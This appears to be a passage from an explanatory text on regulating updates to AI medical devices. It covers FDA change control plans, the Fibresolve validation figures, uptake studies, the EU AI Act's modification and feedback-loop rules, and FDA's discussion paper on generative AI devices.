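In the *description of modifications*, the company lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether software will make the changes automatically.

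The *modification protocol* explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original and the latest one, to catch a slow decline. If a version fails, the company records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, so it can't repeat the test until a version passes by luck.

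The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows why the combined effect matters, since several of its changes had looked beneficial when tested alone.

A company that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and FDA can seize the product or seek a court order. Changing the plan generally requires a new application, so the company can't lower its own pass mark the way it could if it approved its own launches.

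### Inside the plan or outside it

FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change inside the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to find more of them | Looking for collapsed lungs as well |
| Alarm for patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with about the same share of emergencies detected | Predicting emergencies before they begin |
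| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Use on more smartphones with good enough cameras | A version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different standard of correctness |

Retraining made the intensive-care alarm more capable, but the alarm needs a new application because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The change to the ventilator software was in its plan, but the company could not carry out the test it had promised. A plan therefore limits both the result and how a company reaches it.

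### One plan in use

Imvaria's Fibresolve software analyses lung scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors use it as one piece of evidence before deciding on invasive tests. In November 2025, the FDA cleared a plan that lets Imvaria change the model's architecture, add training data, and add inputs such as age, sex and lung function (FDA, 2025). Each new version must perform about as well as the previous one or better. The public summary lists nearly the same tests and risks for all three kinds of change and gives no numerical pass marks.

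The numbers appear in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), which tests version 2. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author. Version 2 combines the original model with a new one that also uses age, sex and the volume of air a patient can breathe out. If the breathing result is missing, the program uses version 1 instead.

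The main measures were *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags, and *specificity*, the share without it whom the program does not flag. Sensitivity had to be above 30% and specificity above 80%, and the test had to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more in either. Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% range) |
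|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both ranges lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. Both also include zero, so the test does not establish that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. SAGE, the gate that counts wins and regressions, would have narrowly rejected the update. Even with wins and regressions weighted equally, it would have required nine wins against two regressions at a 5% error rate. Imvaria's plan allows the update because the plan requires only evidence that the new version is not much worse.

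The fixed minimum prevents losses from adding up over successive updates, which could happen if the company applied the 10-point margin only to the difference between each version and the one before. With 83 patients who have the disease, a version must identify at least 33 to show, at the 5% level, that its sensitivity is above 30%. Version 1 identified 34, so an update that missed two more patients would have failed.

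The test has weaknesses that the pass marks do not address. The cases date from 2005 to 2018, so they cannot show the effects of newer scanners or treatments. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8% of those with the disease. Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison fair, but if Imvaria reuses those patients for every later version, it will face the reuse problem that TRUST tries to correct for.

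### How common are these plans?

Most AI medical devices do not have a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices. If both counts were right and comparable, only 15 of the other 626 devices would have had plans, so the studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently.

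Dabek and colleagues also checked what the plans disclosed. They found a list of changes for 90%, a protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. FDA expects to review all the main parts before it authorises a plan, so some of the missing ones may be in confidential documents, which doctors and patients can't check. Of the devices with a notification scheme, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, which a busy doctor could easily overlook, and 33% used a notice in the software.

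These counts do not separate devices that learn continuously from those that a company retrains from time to time, so they don't show how many devices learn continuously. Fibresolve is one of the retrained devices. In its guidance, FDA allows for both kinds but promises only to consider plans for automatic updates. It suggests that companies set firm limits on what such updates may change and talk to the agency early.

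### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. A change does not count as substantial if the provider defined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The Act does not specify how detailed the description of the change must be. Its concept of a substantial modification also does not match any single concept in the EU's separate law on medical devices, so a company may have to judge the same update by two standards.

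Article 15 of the Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such *feedback loops*. Suppose a hospital program warns doctors that a patient is about to deteriorate, and the patient recovers because they step in. In the records, the warning then looks like a false alarm. A program that retrains on such records will learn not to give warnings for the patients it helped most. A test on similar records could miss the fault, because they would contain the same misleading outcomes.

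Neither rule applies to makers of medical devices yet. Under the Act's original timetable, its high-risk requirements apply to these products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

### Generative AI and the limits of a list

Devices built on language models are harder to fit into a plan because people can ask them almost anything and the answer may vary each time. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is open for comment and sets no policy. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises in the paper that such devices can change through their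 prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails as well as their models. An agent that rewrites its own harness would therefore raise the same questions as one that retrains its weights.

The FDA proposes to test these devices somewhat as medicine tests doctors. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a range of skills and supervisors then observe the doctor at work. Standard tests would similarly measure a device's medical knowledge, its safety and, if it is an agent, its ability to carry out several steps safely. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example through shadow deployment, the medical counterpart of shadow mode in a data centre. The same tests could be repeated after an update, for example under a change control plan. Like the gates for self-editing agents, the tests would protect only the skills they cover.

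FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports this, because a study before release tests one version at one moment, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, so it has a commercial interest in cheaper applications. Its argument is sound for faults that appear quickly and that doctors can reverse. But a company that relies on monitoring would learn of a rare, fatal error only after patients had died.

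Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that FDA will make this trade, because the agency has suggested it before but been reluctant in practice. Lenz also points out that the paper does not explain how a company should define the requirements that would determine its pass marks. This is the main obstacle to a plan for a general language-model agent. Imvaria could set a minimum for sensitivity because Fibresolve answers one question, and surgical samples were available to confirm the diagnosis for nearly 95% of the test patients. A general assistant may help with a tax return, a bereavement and a computer fault on the same day, so almost no change would fall outside its intended use, and no list of tests could cover every way it might fail.

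Giving the system a narrower job makes a plan possible. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a language-model device that FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed medical protocol. Doctors supervise the device. The refund agent could have the same structure, with a language model that talks to customers and fixed rules that control payments.

The shop could then write its own plan. It might allow weekly retraining on conversations that staff have labelled, as long as each version matches the original on a fresh sample of honest and fraudulent claims. A new tool, a higher payment limit or a new source of reward would need separate approval. Requiring approval for new sources of reward could help with faults that no one has thought to test for. This requirement would have triggered a review of OpenAI's April 2025 update, which added a reward based on users' ratings,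 although the reviewers might still have approved it.

Many companies rent their language model from a supplier, who may update it without asking them. In its paper, the FDA asks how makers of medical devices should detect such changes. Innolitics recommends that companies negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of updates. In 2024, Innolitics also proposed rerunning a set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes. The shop could rerun a few hundred old conversations each night. By the next morning, this would reveal a large change in how the agent handles ordinary claims, but it would probably miss a small rise in fraud.
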